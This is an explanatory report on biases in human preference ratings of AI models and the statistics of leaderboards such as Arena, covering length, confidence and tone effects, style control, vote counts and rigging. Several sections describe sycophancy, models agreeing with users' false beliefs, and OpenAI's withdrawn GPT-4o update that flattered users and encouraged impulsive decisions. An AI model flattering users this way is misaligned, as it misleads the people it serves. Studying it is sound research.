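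Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how far this goes by planting errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, some about 100 words long and others about 50, with different kinds of mistakes. They checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had not made the mistakes they wanted. Then 377 paid crowdworkers compared every pair of versions in both screen orders, 5,280 comparisons in all. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200. Four of the versions show the main result:

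| Version | Elo from crowdworkers | Elo from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1,029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1,025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowdworkers rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 58%. The experts rated the short correct answer 137 points above the long one. The errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga.

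Some versions appeared in only about 28 of the experts' comparisons, so the experts' ratings are rough. But major errors lowered a long answer's rating by 270 points with the experts and only 66 with the crowdworkers, a difference too large to be chance. Some of the crowdworkers were probably not reading closely, but carelessness alone would only have brought the ratings closer together. It would not have ranked a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

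Asking about accuracy separately didn't solve the problem. When Wu and Aji did so, the crowdworkers rated the short correct answer at 963 and the short answer with major errors at 955.

Arena's volunteers also favour length. *Polyrating* estimates that in a typical pair of Arena answers the longer one gains 41 rating points from its length. The first and tenth models were only 50 points apart at the time. (If these are ordinary Elo points, 41 of them turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. The paper's own formula uses e where Elo's uses 10, which would make it 53%.)

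LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reached a similar figure by a slightly different method. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other, a fairly ordinary difference, gained the equivalent of about 43 Elo points. The same calculation in April 2025 gave about 41 points, and in July 2025 LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* described the style effects as fairly stable. Voters evidently hadn't learned to discount length as they gained experience with AI models.

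Formatting matters less on average. Headings, bold text and lists make an answer easier to scan, but may also make it look better organised than it is. LMSYS found that, with length held equal, one standard deviation more of each added between 3 and 5 points. When the team left length out of the calculation, lists appeared to add 19 points, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

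### Confident and cheerful answers

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. To see whether raters do this with AI models, Hosking and colleagues had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

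| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction and knew what they were testing for, so the exact rates are uncertain. The cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes. Even so, the crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones.

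Raters gave higher overall quality scores to answers they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68, but the data can't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers sounded more assertive. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did.

They also included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other ratings.

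The effect of a cheerful tone is easier to study in ordinary votes. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used an AI model to sort Arena answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. LMArena thinks this is because some visitors ask a model to insult them and vote for it when it does.

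A 64% win rate corresponds to a 100-point Elo lead, but most of that lead probably isn't due to tone. Cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. Once LMArena accounted for the models, length and formatting, a very positive tone added only about 5 points, compared with 41 for length on the same scale. *Polyrating* also found small effects. A positive tone raised an answer's score by about 8 points and being easy to read raised it by about 11, while formal language lowered it by about 15.

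### Answers that agree with the user

A person who asks about a belief usually thinks it is true, so an answer that agrees with it looks accurate and is pleasant to read. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model habitually seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons made by Anthropic's crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's views, then fitted a regression to find which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. More truthful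 replies were also more likely to win. A shift from 50% to 56% is worth 42 Elo points, so the effect of matching the user's views is at most about as large as the effect of length.

In a second experiment, the team asked crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, to choose between a reply that corrected a common misconception and one that argued persuasively for it. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. None of them had stated the false belief, so the experiment measures how easily a persuasive argument misleads people more than how much they like being agreed with.

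A more recent study both supports and revises these findings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is simply correct. They used an AI model to grade how strongly each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, then compared the replies that raters chose with those they rejected:

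| Source of the comparisons | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak. That is fair for Community Alignment, a dataset from paid raters in five countries, collected to study differences in values. The preference is stronger in the other two datasets, but the large share of pairs with equally agreeable replies makes it look weaker. When one reply was more agreeable, raters in both of those datasets picked it 59% of the time. Some of these replies may have won for other reasons, such as length, which the comparison doesn't control for.

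The paper's main revision concerns when raters reward agreement. They often did so when the user was right about a fact, which is no cause for concern. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the three groups differed. Arena's voters chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. Anthropic's crowdworkers also favoured the more agreeable reply, but by only 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. Some of these categories may hold little more than 100 pairs, so the exact margins are uncertain.

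One explanation is that Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to imagine they had written the requests, and it is easier to accept a correction to a message you didn't write. If so, paid raters may understate how much real users reward flattery. This is a guess, because the models and instructions also differed between the datasets.

### Screen position and fatigue

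Raters can also favour whichever answer they read first or last. Most studies find that this effect is small for people. *Polyrating* estimates it at 2.7 points, plus or minus 2.4, for Arena's voters. Wu and Aji describe their crowdworkers as almost unbiased in one place but as clearly favouring the first answer in another. Their experts leaned towards the second answer.

Position bias is the easiest of these biases to remove, because randomizing which side of the screen each answer appears on largely cancels it. Random placement doesn't cancel a bias toward long answers, because an answer's length is the same on either side.

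Fatigue can strengthen a shared bias as well as add noise, depending on what tired raters do. Suppose A would lead B by 100 points if raters always paid attention, but they are too tired to read the answers in a tenth of the comparisons. If they guess in those cases, A's lead falls to about 90 points. If they pick the longer answer instead, and B's is always longer, the lead falls to 53.

Rater fatigue is hard to detect in ordinary votes. On the version of Arena's site launched in May 2025, visitors can vote again as a conversation continues, and LMArena compared first votes with later ones. Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Tired voters could conceivably cause such a shift, but in later votes the models also have to continue a conversation that other models began. Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline from first to second votes was much smaller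 when the preceding reply had come from another Gemini model, which suggests that the earlier text caused much of the decline.

An organiser with paid raters can run a cleaner test by putting pairs in a random order, including gold comparisons at the start and end of each shift, and checking whether accuracy falls over the shift. They can also estimate the effect of length separately for early and late votes.

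### Holding style equal

Randomising can't separate a model from its own writing style, so organisers correct for style with statistics. In August 2024, LMSYS introduced a method called style control, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry fit. For length, it works as follows:

1. Count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in both answers, L_A and L_B.
2. Compute the relative difference, (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B). This treats 20 tokens against 40 as a large difference (0.33 in size) and 500 against 520 as a small one (0.02).
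3. Rescale these differences so that effects of different features are comparable. Call the result z.
4. Fit all the votes at once with the formula

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γz

Here β is a model's strength, and γ is the effect of length, which is the same for every model. The ranking uses only the β values, so it estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Headings, bold text and lists each have their own term.

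Suppose raters compare models A and B 1,000 times. In half of the comparisons the answers are equally long, and each model wins 50% of the time. In the other half A's answer is longer, and A wins 60%. A wins 55% overall, so an ordinary fit puts it 35 points ahead. A fit with a length term attributes the extra wins to length and rates the models equally. This correction works only because the difference in length varies. If A's answers were always longer by the same proportion, the fit could not separate A's strength from the effect of length using these votes alone, although votes on other models could help.

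Controlling for style changed Arena's ranking considerably. Several models could share a rank:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell 12 places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. Formatting had a small average effect, but it moved Opus further than length did. When LMArena added tone and emoji to the correction in 2025, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

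*Polyrating* generalises the idea. It gives each model a base rating, adjusts it for particular tasks such as coding, and adds terms, the same for every model, for features like length and readability. It initially assumes that each effect and adjustment is near zero, so a feature can't move the ratings much without a reasonable amount of evidence. The results are in rating points, so a bias is easy to compare with the gap between two models.

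Both methods can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. *Polyrating* acknowledges that choosing these features takes considerable manual work. Tokens and headings are easy to count, but correcting for misplaced confidence would require knowing which confident claims were false.

### When style is part of quality

The main objection to style control is that good answers are often long for good reasons. Someone who asks for help with a proof usually wants to see the steps, and numbered instructions are easier to follow than a dense paragraph. LMSYS acknowledges that an answer may become both longer and better when a model writes out its reasoning.

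We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the effect is bias. In the example with 1,000 contests, A's longer answers may have contained more useful information and won because they were better. The data would look the same, and style control would wrongly remove A's lead. Even the experts in Wu and Aji's study rated the long correct answer 133 points above the short correct one, slightly more than the 121-point gap among crowdworkers. The experts may share the same bias, but a 100-word answer can also contain more helpful advice than a 50-word one.

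The choice of correction can decide which model comes first. In the example at the start of this section, B leads by 20 points without a correction. Treating the whole 40-point effect of length as bias puts A ahead by 20. If half of the effect reflects real usefulness, the two models are level.

Experiments are better than regressions for finding out how much of raters' preference for length is bias. An organiser could pad a set of answers without adding information and have raters compare the two versions. Any preference for the padded version would be bias. Wu and Aji came close to this test by planting errors in answers. Their results show that at least some of the preference for length is a mistake, since few people would knowingly choose bad advice because it was longer. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

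Until such trials give a better estimate, it makes sense to publish the ranking both with and without style control. ChatGPT-4o was first either way, but Grok-2 mini's position depended on style control, so a customer considering it would need to decide whether they wanted the extra length and formatting.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a preference for agreeable answers helped a flawed model reach the public. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

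OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. According to its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

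OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Raters' preferences are also unlikely to be the only cause of sycophancy, since Sharma and colleagues found some in an earlier Anthropic model before its reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

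Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of its users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

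A larger user test would probably not have helped. If people prefer a flattering reply when they see it, testing ten times as many people would have produced the same result with a narrower confidence interval.

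## How many comparisons a stable ranking needs

More votes reduce the effect of luck, but they can't remove a bias that most raters share. The number an organiser needs depends mostly on how close the models are in strength. A few dozen votes can show that a strong model beats a weak one, but separating the top two models on a public leaderboard can take tens of thousands.

### One pair of models

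Suppose raters compare models A and B n times, with no ties. If the models are equally good, A's share of the wins averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Statisticians usually call a result significant if equally good models would produce one at least that lopsided less than 5% of the time, which means A's share must be more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%.

The organiser also wants a good chance of passing this test when A really is better. The usual target for this chance, known as the power of the test, is 80%. To reach it, A's true win rate p must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold, so

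p − 0.5 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n

and therefore

n ≈ 1.96/(p − 0.5)²

(The second 1.96 is 1.4 squared, and matches the first by coincidence.)

| True win rate of the better model | Elo gap | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 200 | 30 |
| 64% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 20,000 |

Halving the rating gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to confirm which is ahead. On Arena's November 2026 text leaderboard, about 800 direct votes would probably confirm the leader's 34-point advantage over the fifteenth model, but confirming its seven-point advantage over the second would take about 20,000.

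These figures assume that every vote picks a winner and that every rater pays attention. If 30% of the votes are ties and A wins 55% of the rest, the organiser needs about 1,100 votes instead of 780. If a fifth of the raters' choices are random, a 55% win rate falls to 54%, and the organiser needs about 1,200 votes.

The organiser should also fix the number of votes in advance. Checking the result as votes arrive and stopping once the lead looks significant makes a false winner more likely, because each check is another chance for a lead to look significant by luck. With five evenly spaced checks, two equal models will produce a "significant" winner about 14% of the time, instead of the 5% expected from a single check. With ten checks, the figure is about 19%.

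### Why twenty models don't need 190 separate tests

Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a hundred models form 4,950. Testing every pair separately for a 35-point gap would take 149,000 votes for twenty models and 3.9 million for a hundred.

A Bradley-Terry fit needs far fewer votes because it also uses indirect evidence. If A and B have both met C, their results against C help to place A relative to B. Indirect evidence is weaker because the random error in both sets of results adds up. Matching the precision of 780 direct votes would take about 1,560 votes between A and C and another 1,560 between B and C. But those votes also help to place A, B and C relative to every other model.

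When M models of similar strength all meet equally often, the fit needs only M − 1 times as many votes as a single pair does:

| Models | Possible pairs | Votes if each pair is a separate test | Votes in a joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 20 | 190 | 149,000 | 14,900 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.9 million | 78,000 |

In either of the larger groups, each model takes part in about 1,500 contests. The number of contests per model matters more than the number of different opponents. The organiser can leave out most pairs, as long as the remaining contests link all the models and don't form long chains. If twenty models formed a chain and each faced only its neighbours, the error in the estimated rating gap between the first and last models would have 19 times the variance of the error between two neighbours.

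*Chatbot Arena* reports that the platform had collected about 243,000 votes on 50 models by January 2024. That averages roughly 200 votes per pair of models, enough to detect a 70-point rating gap from direct contests alone. Fitting all the votes jointly could detect a gap of about 14 points between two models with an average number of contests.

That figure is optimistic for two reasons. Votes between very unequal models are less informative. If the stronger model has a 91% chance of winning, a vote provides only about a third as much information as one between evenly matched models. The calculation also assumes that one number per model is enough, which isn't quite true of closely related models.

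Ranking many models also creates more chances for a false discovery. If twenty models were equally good, nine or ten of the 190 pairs would, on average, pass a 5% test for a difference by luck. *Chatbot Arena* deals with this by computing wider confidence intervals, which should contain all the models' true scores at once with the stated probability.

### Choosing the next pair

An organiser can rank models with fewer votes by using the results so far to choose which pair to show next. *Chatbot Arena* describes a rule that chooses each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. For an evenly matched pair with 10 votes, one more vote reduces the standard error of the win rate by 0.74 percentage points. For such a pair with 100 votes, the reduction is 0.025 points, so the rule picks the first pair about 30 times as often.

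The Chatbot Arena team tested the adaptive rule by simulating votes from ratings fitted to 213,576 real ones. To estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, random pairing needed 6,800 votes and the adaptive rule needed 4,400. For the models' scores, random pairing needed 17,200 and the adaptive rule 16,400, a saving of only 5%. This makes sense because the rule directs votes to pairs with uncertain win rates, and fitting all the scores together can already infer much of that information from other contests.

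Other researchers have had similarly modest results with adaptive methods. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared active ranking, which chooses comparisons using confidence bounds, with counting wins in pairs chosen beforehand. With 8 to 256 comparisons, the two methods were almost equally accurate on both datasets. Active ranking also took longer because it needs earlier results to choose the next comparison.

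Adaptive pairing should help more when the organiser only wants to know which model is best. Suppose each of 100 models takes part in 200 contests against random opponents, which takes 10,000 votes. The gap between any two models then has a standard error of about 35 points. If only ten models are within 100 points of the leader, the organiser can drop the other 90 with little risk of losing the best one. Distinguishing models that differ by 35 points among those ten takes another 7,000 votes. The total is 17,000 votes, compared with 78,000 to do the same for all 100 models, but the lower part of the ranking remains imprecise.

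The choice of questions can reduce the number of comparisons even further. The Chatbot Arena team used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on film recommendations. If those were the true win rates, detecting the difference between the models would take fewer than ten programming questions but about 1,800 film questions. With only 30 prompts per topic, though, the true win rate on films could easily be 45% or 60%. A ranking based on programming questions also only shows which model is better at programming.

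### How many comparisons other projects use

Schools had to answer the same question before AI companies did. In comparative judgement, teachers compare pairs of essays or exam scripts, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into marks. Researchers judge the result by its reliability, the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

reliability = (SD² − MSE)/SD²

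SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors.

*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reviews the advice on how many comparisons a stable ranking needs. The best-known figures come from Verhavert and colleagues, who analysed 49 educational assessments in 2019. They found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two items, so ten per item for 40 essays means 200 comparisons in total. A later simulation study recommended at least 41 per item, because reliability estimates can be inaccurate with fewer.

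Kinnear and colleagues then analysed 101 datasets from education and other fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Their regression predicts a reliability of 0.83 with ten comparisons per item and 0.90 with a hundred. But the number of comparisons explained only 28% of the variation in reliability between datasets, so an organiser can't rely on the average. In three of the datasets, ordinary consumers compared cold-brew coffees, ice creams and pizzas. Reliability stayed below 0.8 even with over 100 comparisons per item, probably because people like different foods.

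Among datasets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, average reliability was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. Earlier research had shown that adaptive pairing inflates this measure of reliability. A likely reason is that it rarely compares two items again once early results, including lucky ones, have moved them apart. An organiser who pairs adaptively should check the ranking against a separate set of random pairs, or have a second group of raters repeat the comparisons.

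Ten comparisons per item would be far too few for leading AI models, whose ratings are much closer together than those of school essays. In comparative judgement, the standard deviation of the fitted scores is typically at least 260 Elo points (1.5 in natural-log units). If the true ratings of a group of AI models had a standard deviation of 20 points, reaching a reliability of 0.70 would take about 700 contests per model, and reaching 0.90 would take about 2,700.

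A recent study of video models gives a more useful benchmark. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, had six models make videos from the same 50 prompts. Seven raters cast 2,696 votes on pairs of these videos, or about 900 contests per model:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,614 | 1,595 to 1,635 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1,572 | 1,552 to 1,592 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1,518 | 1,500 to 1,538 |
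| LTX-2 | 1,479 | 1,460 to 1,500 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1,462 | 1,443 to 1,482 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1,355 | 1,333 to 1,376 |

The intervals extend about 20 points in each direction, as the formulas above predict for 900 contests. Inbasekar and colleagues treat the three middle models, which are within 57 points of each other, as tied. This is more cautious than necessary, because the interval for Wan v2.2 lies entirely above Hunyuan's. LTX-2 and Hunyuan, 17 points apart, are too close to separate.

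Their caution may still be wise, because the intervals treat the 2,696 votes as independent. Each model made only one video per prompt, so a model that happened to make a poor one lost several votes because of it. When the team had an AI judge score the same videos and allowed for luck in the choice of prompts, the intervals extended 55 to 70 points in each direction. The AI judge's ranking used only 750 comparisons, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

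Statisticians allow for repeated questions by calculating an effective number of votes. If raters vote m times on each question, and votes on the same question have a correlation of r, then n votes are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 votes on each of 50 questions and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 votes are worth about 208. An organiser who wants to know how models do on questions in general should therefore collect more questions before collecting more votes on each.

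One of the seven WorldJen raters judged all 750 pairs of videos twice and made the same choice 90% of the time, while different raters agreed only 67% of the time on average. If the other raters were as consistent, they disagreed mainly because their standards or tastes differed. A thousand more votes from the same seven people would measure their tastes more precisely but reveal little about anyone else's.

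This problem is smaller on Arena because it has new questions and new voters every day. As of April 2026, Arena's policy (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*) is to list a model only after its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. At 1,000 votes, the interval would be about ±20 points. That is precise enough to place a new model roughly, but not to rank close rivals near the top.

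### Measuring a rater takes hundreds of answers

Scoring raters by gold comparisons involves the same arithmetic. Suppose one rater is right 80% of the time and another 70% of the time. If each answers n gold comparisons, the difference between their scores has a variance of

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3)/n = 0.37/n

For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference of 0.1 must be 2.8 standard deviations. This requires n = 2.8² × 0.37/0.1², or about 290 gold comparisons for each rater. Narimanzadeh and colleagues paid 20 US cents per comparison. At that rate, testing each rater would cost $58, in addition to the cost of the comparisons used for the ranking.

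Giving both raters the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. If the raters tend to get the same ones wrong, so that exactly one of them is right on 20% of the questions, about 155 questions are enough. If their errors are unrelated, using the same questions doesn't reduce the number.

The rater scores in *am-ELO* and in the image study that tested BBQ rest on much less evidence, with a minimum of 50 votes per rater in the first and fewer than 40 comparisons per crowdsourced rater in the second. Even if every one of those votes had been a gold comparison, there would have been only a small chance of separating the two raters:

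| Gold comparisons per rater | Chance of a significant difference | Chance that the worse rater scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 21% | 12% |
| 100 | 38% | 5% |
| 290 | 80% | 0.3% |

In practice the chances are lower still, because ordinary votes have no answer key and many of them concern models that are nearly equal.

Finding a rater who guesses is much easier. About 20 gold comparisons are enough to show that a rater who is right 80% of the time beats chance. Short tests are therefore good for removing people who aren't paying attention, but organisers shouldn't use them to set pay or rank competent raters. Methods such as BBQ can still improve a ranking of outputs when each rater's score is uncertain, because errors across many raters' scores partly cancel out.

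### Two votes out of 57,477

A leaderboard with a huge number of votes can still depend on a handful of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that contributed most, and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed.

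| Dataset | Votes removed to change the leader | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models that search the web) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena made its top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4, swap places. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a much weaker one. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for C++ project ideas. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, it chose GPT-4's both times.

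Upsets like these have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry fit, as they do on Elo updates. Removing a loss by a model that had a 95% chance of winning changes its rating nearly twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent.

In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. She argues that if first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume the top-ranked model will consistently do better in use.

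She is right, but a few votes can reverse the order mainly because the two models are so close. Suppose A has beaten B 510 times and lost 490 times. Deleting 21 of A's wins puts B ahead. But even if the models were equal, luck would typically give one of them a lead of around 32 votes, so a lead of 20 is not good evidence that A is better. Similarly, if two votes can reverse the order of the GPT-4 models, the models were almost exactly tied, and a user would have lost very little by choosing either.

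The percentages are also hard to compare between datasets. With n votes between two models, a lead has to be about 1.96√n votes to be statistically significant. That is 6.2% of 1,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million. Removing a tiny share of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, can therefore erase a significant lead in a large dataset.

Huang and colleagues' other experiments support this reading. When they removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in all the other datasets it stayed the same every time. When they deleted every contest involving the second-placed model, it took 38 further deletions to change the leader. Without the second to fifth models, it took 63. That is still only 0.1% of the votes, but it shows how much of the fragility came from close rivals.

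Confidence intervals don't remove the problem entirely. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by whether their intervals overlapped, as Arena did at the time, removing 29 votes was enough to change which models shared first place. Any rule with a cut-off has this weakness, because a model may be very close to the cut-off.

MT-Bench was the most robust of these datasets. It has 80 carefully written questions, and most of its raters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the questions and the raters' expertise explain the result. They may well be part of the reason, but MT-Bench also covers only six models, so its leader may have had a larger lead. Separating these explanations would require both ordinary and expert votes on the same six models.

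### Careless and coordinated votes

Huang and colleagues also summarise research on bad votes, including a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random votes aren't spread evenly in practice, and when several models are within a few points of each other, a small change in rating can move one past several others.

On the real Arena, carelessness seems to narrow the gaps between models. The Chatbot Arena team asked two graduate students to check a sample of contests involving GPT-4-Turbo, using a search engine where necessary. Against Llama-2-13b, GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the Arena users' votes but 89% and 87% of the two students' votes. These shares imply Elo leads of 254, 370 and 329 points, respectively. The team thinks users sometimes missed factual errors.

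Coordinated votes do more harm because they all push in the same direction. Min and colleagues showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) that a few hundred manipulated votes could significantly change the top of a ranking based on 1.7 million. The effect depends on the manipulated share of a model's votes, so collecting more votes doesn't help if that share stays the same. If voters support a model in 1% of its contests regardless of what it writes, and it would otherwise have won half of them, its rating rises by about 3.5 points. That is half the gap between first and second place on Arena in November 2026.

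Organisers can make manipulation harder by requiring people to log in, limiting how often they vote and looking for unusual patterns. *Chatbot Arena* describes a test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and flags users who repeatedly go against them. The team tried it on 25 users who had sent meaningless or repetitive prompts and 25 ordinary users. In its stricter setting, the test flagged 13 suspicious users and one ordinary user. So a flag was usually right, but the test missed almost half of the suspicious users, some of whom behaved normally part of the time. It could also flag an honest person with unusual tastes, as could other scores based on agreement.

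### Publishing only the best result

A company can also gain points without any bad votes, by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. Suppose the versions are equally good. Luck will push some scores up and others down, and the company will publish whichever was luckiest. If each score has a standard deviation of s, the best of N scores is on average c × s too high, where c is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With 1,000 votes per version, s is about 11 Elo points, and with 3,000 votes it is about 6.3:

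| Versions tested | Average inflation with 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

This inflation disappears if the company collects a new set of votes on the chosen version. If the organiser adds new votes to the old ones instead, the inflation shrinks gradually. A score that is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes would be about 9 points too high after another 2,000, and 2 points too high after another 20,000.

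Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) brought this practice to wide attention in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed data on 2 million Arena contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release. Many of the team worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. They had begun the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few contests.

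They then tested private entry themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model that answers questions about images. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, since a 17-point difference is not unusual when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. But this reply doesn't address the objection that a company allowed to discard the lower score can publish the higher one, which would be about 6 points too high on average.

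The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues summarise their simulation as showing a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but elsewhere they give about 50 points from twenty. Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. Arena estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, close to the 14 points in the table, which falls to about 12 if 30% of the votes are ties.

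Larger gains are possible if the versions differ in true strength. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version receives 1,000 votes. The highest score will be about 35 points above their average true rating. About 27 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the other 8 are luck. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems large for versions of one model.

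Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model, and most of the gain in this example is real. But the gain is only in winning votes on Arena, and new votes won't remove it. A company that tests ten versions can choose the one whose style best suits Arena's voters, while a company that enters one version has to guess what they prefer. Arena says that any company may submit several versions, subject to capacity, and that larger labs test more because they build more. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

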